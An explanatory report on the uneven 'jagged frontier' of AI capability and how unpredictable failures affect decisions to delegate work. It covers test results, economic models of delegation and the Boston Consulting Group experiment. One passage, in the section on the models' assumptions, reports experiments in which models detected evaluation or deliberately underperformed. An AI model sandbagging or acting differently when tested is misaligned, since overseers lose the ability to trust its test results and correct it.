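# The jagged capability frontier: does unpredictable AI failure stop people from delegating?

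## What the jagged frontier is and why averages can mislead

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) does well and those it does badly. The boundary does not follow what people find easy or hard, so a system may rewrite a large computer program correctly and then fail a question that most adults answer at once. The term comes from research on office work and has since spread to economics, AI testing and public policy. The frontier matters most to people deciding whether to delegate work to AI. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, produces an average score, but a user cannot tell from an average whether the system will do a particular task correctly.

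*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares how seven large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, answer two questions: whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 metres away, and whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away when the car needs cleaning. Six of the seven favoured walking in both cases, and did so on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved toward driving. Altering the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The models' answers thus depended mostly on distance, which is enough to decide the coffee question and most other errands. A test made up of ordinary errands would therefore give these models a high average score without revealing the flaw. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this pattern "salience bias",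 in which a stated number leads a model to overlook an unstated requirement.

Newer models have similar gaps elsewhere. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on groups of four easy questions that differ only in surface details. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three required the same reasoning but had 11 failures in 324 attempts.

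### Origin of the terms

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the older phrase, "jagged technological frontier", in a September 2023 working paper on an experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They later published the study in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They described a frontier where AI does some tasks easily while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", are beyond it.

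Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, proposed the term "jagged intelligence" in a July 2024 social media post of the same name. He described models that could solve complex mathematics problems yet got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger, and said of such successes and failures that "it's not always obvious which is which". Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting paper, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, collected the exchange for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and judged that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

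The two phrases rest on different comparisons. Karpathy compared a model's output with human standards, while Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who did not. By their measure, a task is inside the frontier if using AI improves people's results and outside it if using AI worsens them, and their experiment found tasks of both kinds. The frontier's position therefore depends on the user as well as the AI. If a tool gets a fifth of legal queries wrong, using it to answer them could be inside the frontier for a lawyer who spots the errors and outside it for a client who cannot.

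### Four properties that people run together

Suppose an accounts office puts 100 invoices through an AI system and it misreads about ten. Very different systems can have this same average error rate of 10 percent.

| System | Where the errors fall | Uneven across tasks? | Same result on a second run? | Can the clerk foresee the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On every invoice in a foreign currency | Yes | Yes | Yes, after learning the rule |
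| B | On ten invoices that look like all the others | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | On any invoice, with a one-in-ten chance each time | No | No | No, though the clerk may know the odds |

The last three columns correspond to uneven ability, run-to-run inconsistency and unpredictability, meaning how poorly a user can tell in advance which tasks the system will fail. A little algebra shows how they fit together. Let pᵢ be the chance that the system gets task i right, and P the average of those chances over all tasks. Then

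P(1 − P) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left side is the uncertainty about a randomly drawn task for someone who knows only the average. The first term on the right measures unevenness and the second measures run-to-run inconsistency. For all three invoice systems the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is entirely unevenness in A and B and entirely inconsistency in C. The equation doesn't distinguish A from B because they differ in what the clerk can see beforehand. Unpredictability is the 0.09 minus the unevenness explained by visible features, such as the currency. It is zero for A and 0.09 for B and C. Experience could lower B's figure if the clerk found some sign that marks the invoices B gets wrong. No such sign exists for C, so only a more consistent system or a check on the output would help.

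Uneven ability alone does little harm. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers without error but cannot summarise a paragraph. Its average score across all office tasks would be very low, yet everyone knows which tasks to give it. Some failures of AI models are nearly as easy to plan around. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. Anyone who has read these results knows not to give those models such puzzles.

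The harder cases for a user are mixtures of B and C, and Kelly and colleagues found many of them. They gave each model 544 questions, in 136 groups of four, and asked each question six times. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but their chance of getting all four questions in a group right every time, in four attempts at each, averaged 85.8 percent. Part of that drop is expected, because sixteen correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions that it failed only on some.

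The more troublesome result for users is that one failure does little to predict the next. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between results on questions in the same group of four was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that a model passes or fails all four together. In most groups with any failure, the model failed only one question, so someone who had watched it pass the other three would have had little reason to expect trouble. Broad types of failure were easier to identify. Errors in reading images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is a good reason to check anything that depends on a picture. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so their failure rates do not apply to everyday use. They also did not ask users to predict where models would fail.

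Repeated runs of the car-wash question show why consistent failures are easier to learn than intermittent ones. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. According to the tester's own summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, GPT-5 answered correctly seven times in ten, while the later GPT-5.2 never did. Someone who asked only once would see GPT-5.2 fail but would usually see GPT-5 succeed, and could wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had no difficulty with the question.

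Lessons about one system may not help with another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, the two leading models' scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Only 26 of 699 model-task pairs earned full credit on all five runs.

### Why ability is uneven

Patchy training data partly explains why the frontier is jagged. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, and its skills depend on what that collection holds. Notes on Karpathy's April 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, give the example of chess, where the jump in playing strength between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reportedly happened because OpenAI had added chess data.

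Later training makes the pattern even more uneven. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Karpathy (2025) called a major new stage of model training in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy set out three conditions for tasks that a model can practise this way: a fresh attempt can start at any time, many attempts are feasible, and an automatic process can score each one. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions, but strategy does not, nor do tasks that mix common sense with knowledge of a particular situation, so these lag behind. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy added money as a factor, because developers build more practice environments where the resulting skill is useful. They have no strong reason to build one for car-wash errands. On this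 account, the frontier depends on what a program can check and what customers will pay for, neither of which has much to do with how hard people find a task.

A small controlled experiment suggests that unevenness can also arise during learning. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which each board yields five sums, but only the first matters for predicting what comes next. After training, a simple statistical readout of a network's internal state recovered the first sum 97 to 98 percent of the time and the other four 5 to 10 percent of the time, so the networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that was useful for prediction. Their average error was tiny, but on sequences constructed for the test, their predicted probabilities were off by as much as 0.25. Giving a network the exact sums removed many of the errors but not all,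 so gaps in the arithmetic explain only part of the problem. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

### People are uneven too

Critics of the idea can fairly reply that humans also fail easy questions. When the car-wash tester put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, 71.5 percent chose to drive and more than a quarter got it wrong, some perhaps because they clicked without reading. In the trials for *Humanity's First Exam*, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

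Karpathy pointed out in a 2024 post that people's abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* likewise argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this is not true of AI. An employer who sees an applicant prove a theorem can assume that the applicant can count. The same inference can fail badly with a model. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models.

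People may also have a better sense of their own limits. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, judge that human experts, though far from perfect at this, typically know where their competence ends in a way that current models do not. A colleague who says "ask someone else about that" saves others from having to discover those limits themselves. But the evidence about people is too thin to support the argument fully. Kelly and colleagues asked each person a question only once and never tested people on its three near-copies, so there is no human score to compare with the models' consistency scores.

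### Delegation and the question to test

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. By late 2026, agents can do far more than the chatbots that miscounted letters in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has a system that can complete clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

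People can use AI in two ways. In assistance, a person works with the AI's output and decides what to keep. In delegation, the person hands the task over and the result takes effect with little or no checking. In either case, a user can over-rely on the AI by using its output where it is wrong, or under-rely on it by refusing its output where it is right. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) expects both errors, with some users avoiding a valuable tool for fear of rare, severe failures and others adopting it but delegating the wrong tasks.

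A clerk who knows that invoice system A fails only on foreign invoices can delegate the other 90, do the ten foreign ones by hand and have no errors. With system B, the clerk can delegate all 100 and accept about ten errors, or delegate none and give up 90 correct results. Checking every invoice would catch the errors, but the clerk would then be using the system for assistance rather than delegating the work to it.

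The question is whether unpredictability, more than the average error rate, keeps people from knowing when to delegate. A direct test would give users systems with the same average error rate and run-to-run consistency, and vary only how easily users can foresee the failures. Researchers would then separately count the tasks users kept that the system would have done correctly and the tasks users delegated that the system got wrong. Measuring only how much people use the system would miss the second kind of mistake, since misled users may delegate freely. A second test would vary the average error rate while keeping failures equally easy to foresee. If this changed the two counts more than the first test did, the average error rate would be the larger obstacle.

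## Theory: when unpredictability costs more than the error rate

A user's loss from not knowing which tasks an AI system will fail depends on how much harm an error does and how hard it is to catch. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this loss formally, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the main idea.

### A worked decision

Suppose a firm can give each task to an AI agent or leave it to an employee, with these illustrative figures. A task the employee does counts as 0. A correct result from the agent is worth B = 10, because it frees the employee's time, and an unnoticed error costs L = 100. Checking a result costs c = 4 and catches every error, and the employee then redoes any task the agent got wrong. The agent succeeds on a share p = 0.9 of the tasks.

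| Policy | Value per task | With p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every task to the employee | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate everything unchecked (blind use) | pB − (1 − p)L | −1 |
| Use the agent on everything and check every result | pB − c | 5 |
| Know in advance which tasks will fail and delegate the rest | pB | 9 |

Using the agent without checking its work loses money, even though it gets nine tasks in ten right. If the firm cannot foresee the failures, its best policy is to check everything, which yields a value of 5. Being able to foresee them raises the value to 9. Unchecked use would need a success rate of about 99.1 percent to match that.

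An agent with a lower success rate can therefore be more useful. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and the firm can foresee the failures, each task is worth 8 on average. If an agent succeeds on 98 percent of tasks but nobody can foresee the failures, each task is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 on average if the firm checks nothing and 5.8 if it checks everything.

To find what foresight is worth in general, subtract the best of the first three policies from pB:

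value of knowing in advance = min{(1 − p)L, pB, c}.

Each term is the cost of one option the firm has without foresight. It can accept the errors at a cost of (1 − p)L, give up the agent's correct results at a cost of pB, or pay c for checks. The firm will choose the cheapest option, so foresight saves it only the cost of that option. Here the costs are 10, 9 and 4, so foresight is worth 4.

The cost of unpredictability therefore depends on the error rate. With these stakes, foresight is worth 4 at any success rate from 40 to 96 percent, but only 1 at 99 percent, and nothing if the agent never fails. Foresight also adds little when errors cost little. If L is 5 instead of 100, blind use of the 90 percent agent yields 8.5, and foresight adds just 0.5. The 98 percent agent is then worth 9.7 under blind use, compared with 8 for the 80 percent agent. With the other figures unchanged, the 80 percent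 agent comes out ahead only if an error costs more than 90. Even with L at 100, if c is below 1.8, the firm does better to check everything the 98 percent agent produces than to use the 80 percent agent.

Both quantities vary widely across real tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility among the features that should govern delegation. Software can check a mathematical proof, so c is close to zero, while open-ended research needs expensive human oversight. People can discard a drafted email but cannot take back a sent one, and a deleted database or a completed trade may also be irreversible. An agent with the same pattern of failures in both tasks could therefore be fit to draft a firm's emails but not to send them.

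Foresight is usually partial. Suppose a warning sign marks 20 of every 100 tasks, including eight of the ten that will fail. The firm does best by checking the marked tasks and delegating the other 80, which earns 6.2 per task. That is more than the 5 it earns with no foresight but well below the 9 it would earn with perfect foresight, mostly because the two unmarked failures cost 100 each.

So far the firm has known the success rate. A firm that wrongly believes its 90 percent agent succeeds 98 percent of the time will delegate everything, expecting 7.8 per task and getting −1. If it believes the rate is 35 percent, it will keep every task and forgo the 5 per task it could have earned by delegating and checking the results. An accurate average would correct both mistakes, but the firm would still have to pay for checks because it could not tell the good results from the bad.

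### Errors as gaps in knowledge

The worked example takes the success rate as given. Gans's January 2026 model derives errors from how the tasks a system already knows are spaced. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and these numbers follow a Brownian path, a jagged curve that drifts at random. The difference between two tasks' answers is random, with a variance equal to the distance between the tasks, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers and distant tasks may have very different ones.

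The system knows the right answer at points scattered at random along the line, with an average density of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points it draws a straight line, which is the best possible guess on this evidence. If the points are a distance X apart and the task lies a distance s from one of them, the expected squared error is

σ² = s(X − s)/X.

The error, σ², is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it reaches X/4. It averages X/6 across the gap, and longer gaps have larger errors throughout. The user gets 1 − σ²/q from using the system on a task and 0 from not using it. The constant q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when stakes are low or checking is easy. A user who could see σ² would use the system whenever it was below q.

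A user who cannot see where the gaps lie faces the inspection paradox: a randomly chosen task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. For the same reason, passengers who arrive at a bus stop at random wait longer than the average interval between buses suggests. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80 percent of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average, but would be right to refuse it because the average they would experience is 6.8 metres.

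With randomly scattered points, the average gap is 1/λ but the gap around an average task is 2/λ. Dividing by six gives an average error of 1/(3λ), so blind use is worthwhile only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

An evaluator who gave every gap equal weight would put the error at 1/(6λ), half its true value.

The blind user's payoff falls in proportion to the squared error, so two systems with the same average squared error over the user's tasks are equally good for blind use, however the errors are distributed. The inspection paradox affects how to calculate that average correctly, but it doesn't show that unpredictability itself makes users worse off. Unevenness has a separate effect when Gans adds an extra penalty for large errors, which might apply where mistakes lead to lawsuits. High-stakes users may then prefer a system with a worse average but fewer extreme errors, while low-stakes users prefer the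 one with the better average.

In this account, larger models have more known points. Doubling the density shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the experienced average to 3.4. But the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on long spans, so the experienced average remains 1.36 times the simple one. Errors shrink everywhere, but their relative unevenness stays the same. This result follows from the assumption that developers add knowledge at random. If they spaced the same number of points equally, the average error would be half as large. The most useful place to add one more point is the middle of the longest gap.

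### What a user gains by seeing the errors coming

Gans compares the blind user with an ideal one who sees the expected error on each task before deciding. The gain depends only on the ratio of the user's tolerance q to the average error. Gans's formulas give the values below, on a scale where an error-free answer is worth 1.

| Tolerance ÷ average error | Blind use | Best choice without foresight | With foresight | Gain from foresight |
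|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 (do not use) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

When blind use just breaks even, the ideal user delegates about 62 percent of tasks and gets a third of the value of a perfect system. Once the average error is a quarter of what the user can tolerate, foresight adds almost nothing. In the worked decision, if checking is impossible, foresight is also most valuable where blind use breaks even, at a success rate of 90.9 percent. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough. On this theory, unpredictability is a large obstacle for systems near the break-even point but a small one for systems well past it.

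The ideal user, whom Gans calls "calibrated", needs more than calibration in the usual sense. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate over many tasks. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and reports 90 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user choose among tasks. The user also needs discrimination, meaning that the agent's confidence is higher on tasks where it will succeed than on tasks where it will fail. Agent benchmarks measure calibration and discrimination separately.

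*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite case, in which an AI adviser's probabilities are badly calibrated but discriminate perfectly. A person who thinks rain is 50 percent likely will be offered a bet on it at a price not yet known. The adviser puts the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. The person believes that the adviser is far too cautious, and that it always rains when the adviser answers 60 and never when the adviser answers 40. On these beliefs, letting the adviser decide is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better at prices between 0.40 and 0.60, because the adviser then buys only the winning bets.

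The example is part of Herrmann and colleagues' wider argument about how much trust delegation requires. They show that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with the agent's values and complete deference to its expectations. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, and can be rational even when the agent's judgement and values are both imperfect. Unpredictability therefore need not rule out delegation, provided the user can identify some kinds of task that the agent does well.

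### Learning where the system works

Users may be able to discover those kinds of task by trying the system and checking the results. Gans models this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats reliability as an unknown surface on which nearby tasks have similar heights, so each check also gives information about neighbouring tasks. If a user always tests the task whose reliability is least certain, then after t checks the largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ measures how complicated the surface is and itself grows with t.

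For a surface as rough as a Brownian path, the growth rates Gans cites imply that halving this bound takes about four times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension, and about 64 times as many if they vary along five. That fits the idea that people can master a narrow, repetitive workflow quickly but an open-ended job only slowly. Gans calls the result "a speed limit on mastery", which is too strong. The theorem sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum pace of learning but does not rule out faster learning.

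Caution can stop users from learning what an AI system can do. Suppose a law office uses an AI system only for tasks that have gone well before, such as summarising letters. If a new version can review leases reliably, nobody will notice, because nobody gives it leases. In Gans's model, improvements too far from a user's past experience have no effect until the user tries something new. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Improvements close to familiar tasks are easier to find, because success on one task makes a user more willing to try similar ones.

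The trap leads to under-reliance. To isolate this effect, Gans assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one on any task. Real updates do not always meet this condition. GPT-5.2, for example, did worse than GPT-5 in Wunderlich's car-wash test. If updates can also remove abilities, users who rely on old experience may delegate tasks that are no longer safe, and continued caution about other tasks becomes more reasonable.

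### Over-delegation to save effort

People can also delegate too much when they know the odds. Suppose the employee in the worked decision gets the full benefit of a correct result but bears only 20 of the 100 lost to an error. Blind use is then worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the employee, while checking everything is worth 5. The employee therefore skips the checks, and the firm's value per task falls from 5 to −1.

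Gans obtains a similar result by considering the effort of doing the task by hand. A worker who wants to avoid that effort will delegate even when the expected value to the organisation is somewhat below zero. If avoiding the effort is worth 0.25 to the worker, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1, the worker delegates whenever the organisation's expected loss from blind use is less than 0.25 per task. The problem is worse if a manager approved the system because of an overly favourable benchmark.

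Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller model in which checks are imperfect. The worker can do the task, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check. More effort on checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task and may also get it wrong. The best choice is always one of these three options, never a mixture, so a small difference in how well a worker checks can cause an abrupt change in behaviour.

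Their illustrative figures show how a rational worker can harm an employer by delegating. The worker succeeds on 75 percent of tasks and the AI on 65 percent. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30 percent of the worker's effort costs. A worker who cannot spot any AI errors and whose effort cost is 2 gets 2.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating. The worker therefore delegates, and the employer's value falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

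Better AI can make this worse. When the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, another worker with an effort cost of 1 still works by hand. If the rate rises to 70 percent, that worker also delegates, and the employer's value from that worker drops from 7.2 to 6.2. The effect is reversed for workers who are good at finding errors, because delegation saves them time and their checks protect the result. Huang and colleagues find similar patterns when tasks vary in difficulty. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more.

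Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched expert labels on 17 cases when working alone and 15 when using the AI's output, while the AI alone matched on 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with AI. Huang and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the theory.

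In the basic version of this model, every task is equally hard and everyone knows the success rates, so over-delegation can occur without a jagged frontier or a mistaken user. Workplace over-reliance like that seen in the Boston Consulting Group experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that people misjudged where the AI would fail. A study would also have to establish what the people delegating stood to lose from errors, and whether they would have checked more if the loss had been their own.

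### How well the assumptions hold

Gans places tasks on a single line to keep the mathematics simple, but shows that the inspection paradox also holds in many dimensions. The gaps become regions around the known points, and a random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. The size of the effect may differ because it depends on how errors grow with distance. The single-line model also leaves out the user's own strengths, because it gives doing a task by hand the same value everywhere. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) allow AI to be stronger than people in some dimensions of knowledge and weaker in others. They study labour income, but their model's structure is closer than Gans's to the frontier in the consulting study.

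A more serious difficulty is that users may not know which tasks are neighbours. In Gans's model, error changes smoothly along the line, so a success is good evidence about similar tasks. But Kelly and colleagues found that an AI model's results on near-identical questions were only weakly related. If tasks that look alike to people are far apart for the system, experience will generalise poorly and users will learn more slowly than Gans's model implies. Gans also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same question, which leaves out run-to-run inconsistency that experience cannot remove.

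Gans also assumes that the system always makes the best possible guess from what it knows, so its errors come only from missing knowledge and the formula for σ² measures them exactly. Real models also make systematic mistakes when they have all the information they need, as with the car-wash question. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. They also cite controlled experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed below their ability. A user who relies on such a system's own confidence, or on its test results, will do worse than Gans's ideal user. Gans acknowledges that noise in the signal reduces the gain from foresight, and that with enough noise the user gains nothing over blind use.

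The claim about benchmarks needs the most qualification. Benchmarks make a system look twice as reliable as it is only if they give every gap equal weight while users encounter gaps in proportion to their length. Some benchmark designers instead look for failures, as Kelly and colleagues did. Developers may also have trained their systems to do well on heavily used tasks, in which case a benchmark could understate reliability. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, states more carefully that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are those the system handles worst.

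*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. An overall score is therefore a poor guide for many firms, but the mapping does not show whether agents do worse on the work that benchmarks neglect. *Position*, a paper on benchmarks in clinical AI, argues that many systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest scores brought clinical benefit.

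Gans recommends that providers publish results by type of task, so that organisations can weight them by their own mix of work. Suppose a system gets 95 percent of programming tasks and 75 percent of insurance forms right. It would score 91 percent on a benchmark that is four-fifths programming and one-fifth forms, but an insurer with the opposite mix should expect 79 percent. With separate scores, the insurer could work out that figure and would have a reason to check forms more often than code, but it still would not know which forms the system will get wrong.

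## The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the jagged frontier in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The experiment tested how using an AI model affected consultants' performance on work much like their own. The model made them faster on both kinds of work tested. It improved their results on a series of product-development tasks, but made them wrong more often on a business case adapted from the firm's job interviews. The journal *Organization Science* published the final version of the paper in March 2026.

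### Design

The participants were early in their careers and made up about 7 percent of BCG's non-managerial consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 385 of them to 18 short tasks about developing a new shoe, and the other 373 to a single case about a clothing company. Within each group, they also randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, made up of videos and documents on how to use the model effectively. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available. Everyone with access used the version from the end of April 2023, through a chat tool that recorded each prompt and reply.

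Every participant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of individual skill. Those on the shoe tasks spent 30 minutes developing a new drink and then had 90 minutes for the shoe. Those on the clothing case had up to an hour to choose a sales channel for the company, and then up to an hour to answer a question about its brands.

Participants also had a reason to do well. Those who made an honest effort earned a form of recognition that counts toward the annual bonus. The bottom 5 percent of performers lost that recognition, and supervisors heard about the top 20 percent.

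### Gains on the product tasks

The shoe tasks ran from first ideas to launch and included proposing at least ten shoes for a neglected market, dividing footwear buyers into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had confirmed in earlier trials that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to such tasks from simple prompts. MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI, and each answer received three grades.

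Consultants without AI averaged 4.38 for quality. Scores were 29.9 percent higher with GPT-4 and 33.9 percent higher with GPT-4 plus the overview. Consultants with the model also completed 12.2 percent more tasks on average, finishing 91 to 93 percent of the 18, compared with 82 percent without it. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by how long people took to reach the final question. Those with GPT-4 reached it 25.1 percent sooner on average.

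The 2023 working paper put the quality gain at more than 40 percent, and people still quote that figure widely. Its completion and timing results match the journal article's, so the difference in the quality gain comes from the grading. For the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had two graders, drawn from BCG staff and MBA students, score each answer. The MBA students who graded for the journal article gave the group without AI a slightly higher average, 4.38 instead of 4.10. They also scored the AI users closer to that group, with a gap of about 1.4 points instead of 1.65. The smaller gap accounts for most of the drop in the quality gain.

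The figures differed when other graders scored the answers. For the journal version, the researchers hired design students with footwear experience, who regraded all 18 answers and separately rated the creativity of each shoe idea from the first question. GPT-4 also graded the answers.

| Graders | What they graded | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG staff and MBA students (2023) | All 18 answers | 38% | 42.5% |
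| MBA students (2026) | All 18 answers | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Design students | All 18 answers | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Design students | Creativity of single ideas | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 | All 18 answers | 17.1% | 19.0% |

All of them found a gain, but its size depends heavily on who grades and what they look for.

The related claim that AI helps weaker workers most has less support in this experiment than its fame suggests. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the figures from the journal version, a 31 percent improvement for consultants in the lower half on the skill test and 11 percent for those in the upper half. These percentages compare each AI user's score on the shoe tasks with their own earlier score on the drink task. People who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next through luck alone, so the lower half would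 probably have gained more even without AI. Comparing each half with the same half of the group without AI would remove this effect.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the chat logs to measure how much of GPT-4's text people kept. For each answer in the shoe tasks, they counted the character changes needed to turn the closest GPT-4 reply into the submitted answer, and converted the count into a score from 0 (nothing kept) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average score was about 0.87, which a participant could reach by changing a few words per answer. Participants who kept more of the text received higher grades, and those who had seen the overview kept more.

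High scores can mean that people stopped using their own judgement or that they refined their prompts until the reply needed no editing, and the researchers could not tell which. The correlation hints at some under-reliance, since consultants who rewrote GPT-4's answers may have made them worse. Pasting in the model's output did consultants little harm on these tasks.

### The case built to defeat GPT-4

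The clothing case concerned Kleding, a fictional company with separate brands for men, women and children. Participants received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. They had to write the chief executive a memo of 500 to 750 words that named the one brand to invest in for revenue growth, explained why and suggested actions.

The spreadsheet looked complete, and its figures seemed to favour one brand, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant and pointed to a different brand. To give an invented example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing fastest, while a shop manager mentions in an interview that the growth came from a clearance sale the company cannot repeat. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer even when a user supplied the instructions, figures and interviews together, and it needed extensive guidance to do better.

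| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

About 65 percent of consultants in the two AI groups combined chose the correct brand, 19 percentage points fewer than among those working alone. The journal article's abstract mistakenly gives this as "19% less likely". A fall from 84.5 to 65 percent makes a correct answer about 23 percent less likely and more than doubles the share of wrong answers, from 15.5 to 35 percent.

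Most people who used GPT-4 still found the right brand, although the model's answer was wrong. GPT-4 misled about 23 percent of those who would have succeeded alone, or more if it also helped some who would have failed.

The overview of prompting improved results on the shoe tasks but seems to have made them worse here. The gap of about ten points between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), though the overview group also finished faster. The videos on how to get good output from GPT-4 may have raised people's confidence in the model in general without teaching them when to doubt it. That confidence helps when the model is right but does harm when it is wrong.

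That explanation needs evidence about what people did with GPT-4's answers to the case. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that consultants who did badly tended to adopt its output blindly, but the copying measure they cited covers only the shoe tasks. Later work on the chat logs from the clothing case is stronger evidence for the claim.

### Polished wrong answers

AI users wrote better memos even when they recommended the wrong brand. Two groups of graders, BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students, scored each memo for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning without knowing which brand was correct. Average scores were 17.9 percent higher for people who used GPT-4 and 25.1 percent higher for those who also received the overview. The task thus had parts on both sides of the frontier, since GPT-4 helped people present an argument but led some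 of them to the wrong conclusion.

Wrong memos written without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence, and using GPT-4 raised that by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. Correct memos written without AI averaged just under 6. A chief executive who judged the memos on the quality of their arguments would therefore tend to prefer a wrong memo written with AI to a correct one written without it.

The comparison among wrong memos is uncertain because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, compared with 85 who had it. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three points. The two groups also contain different kinds of people, since some AI users who got the case wrong would have got it right alone, and they may be better writers than the consultants who failed without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for the coherence of each person's earlier memo, which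 reduces this problem but may not remove it. The effect across all memos does not have this problem, because the experiment assigned AI at random.

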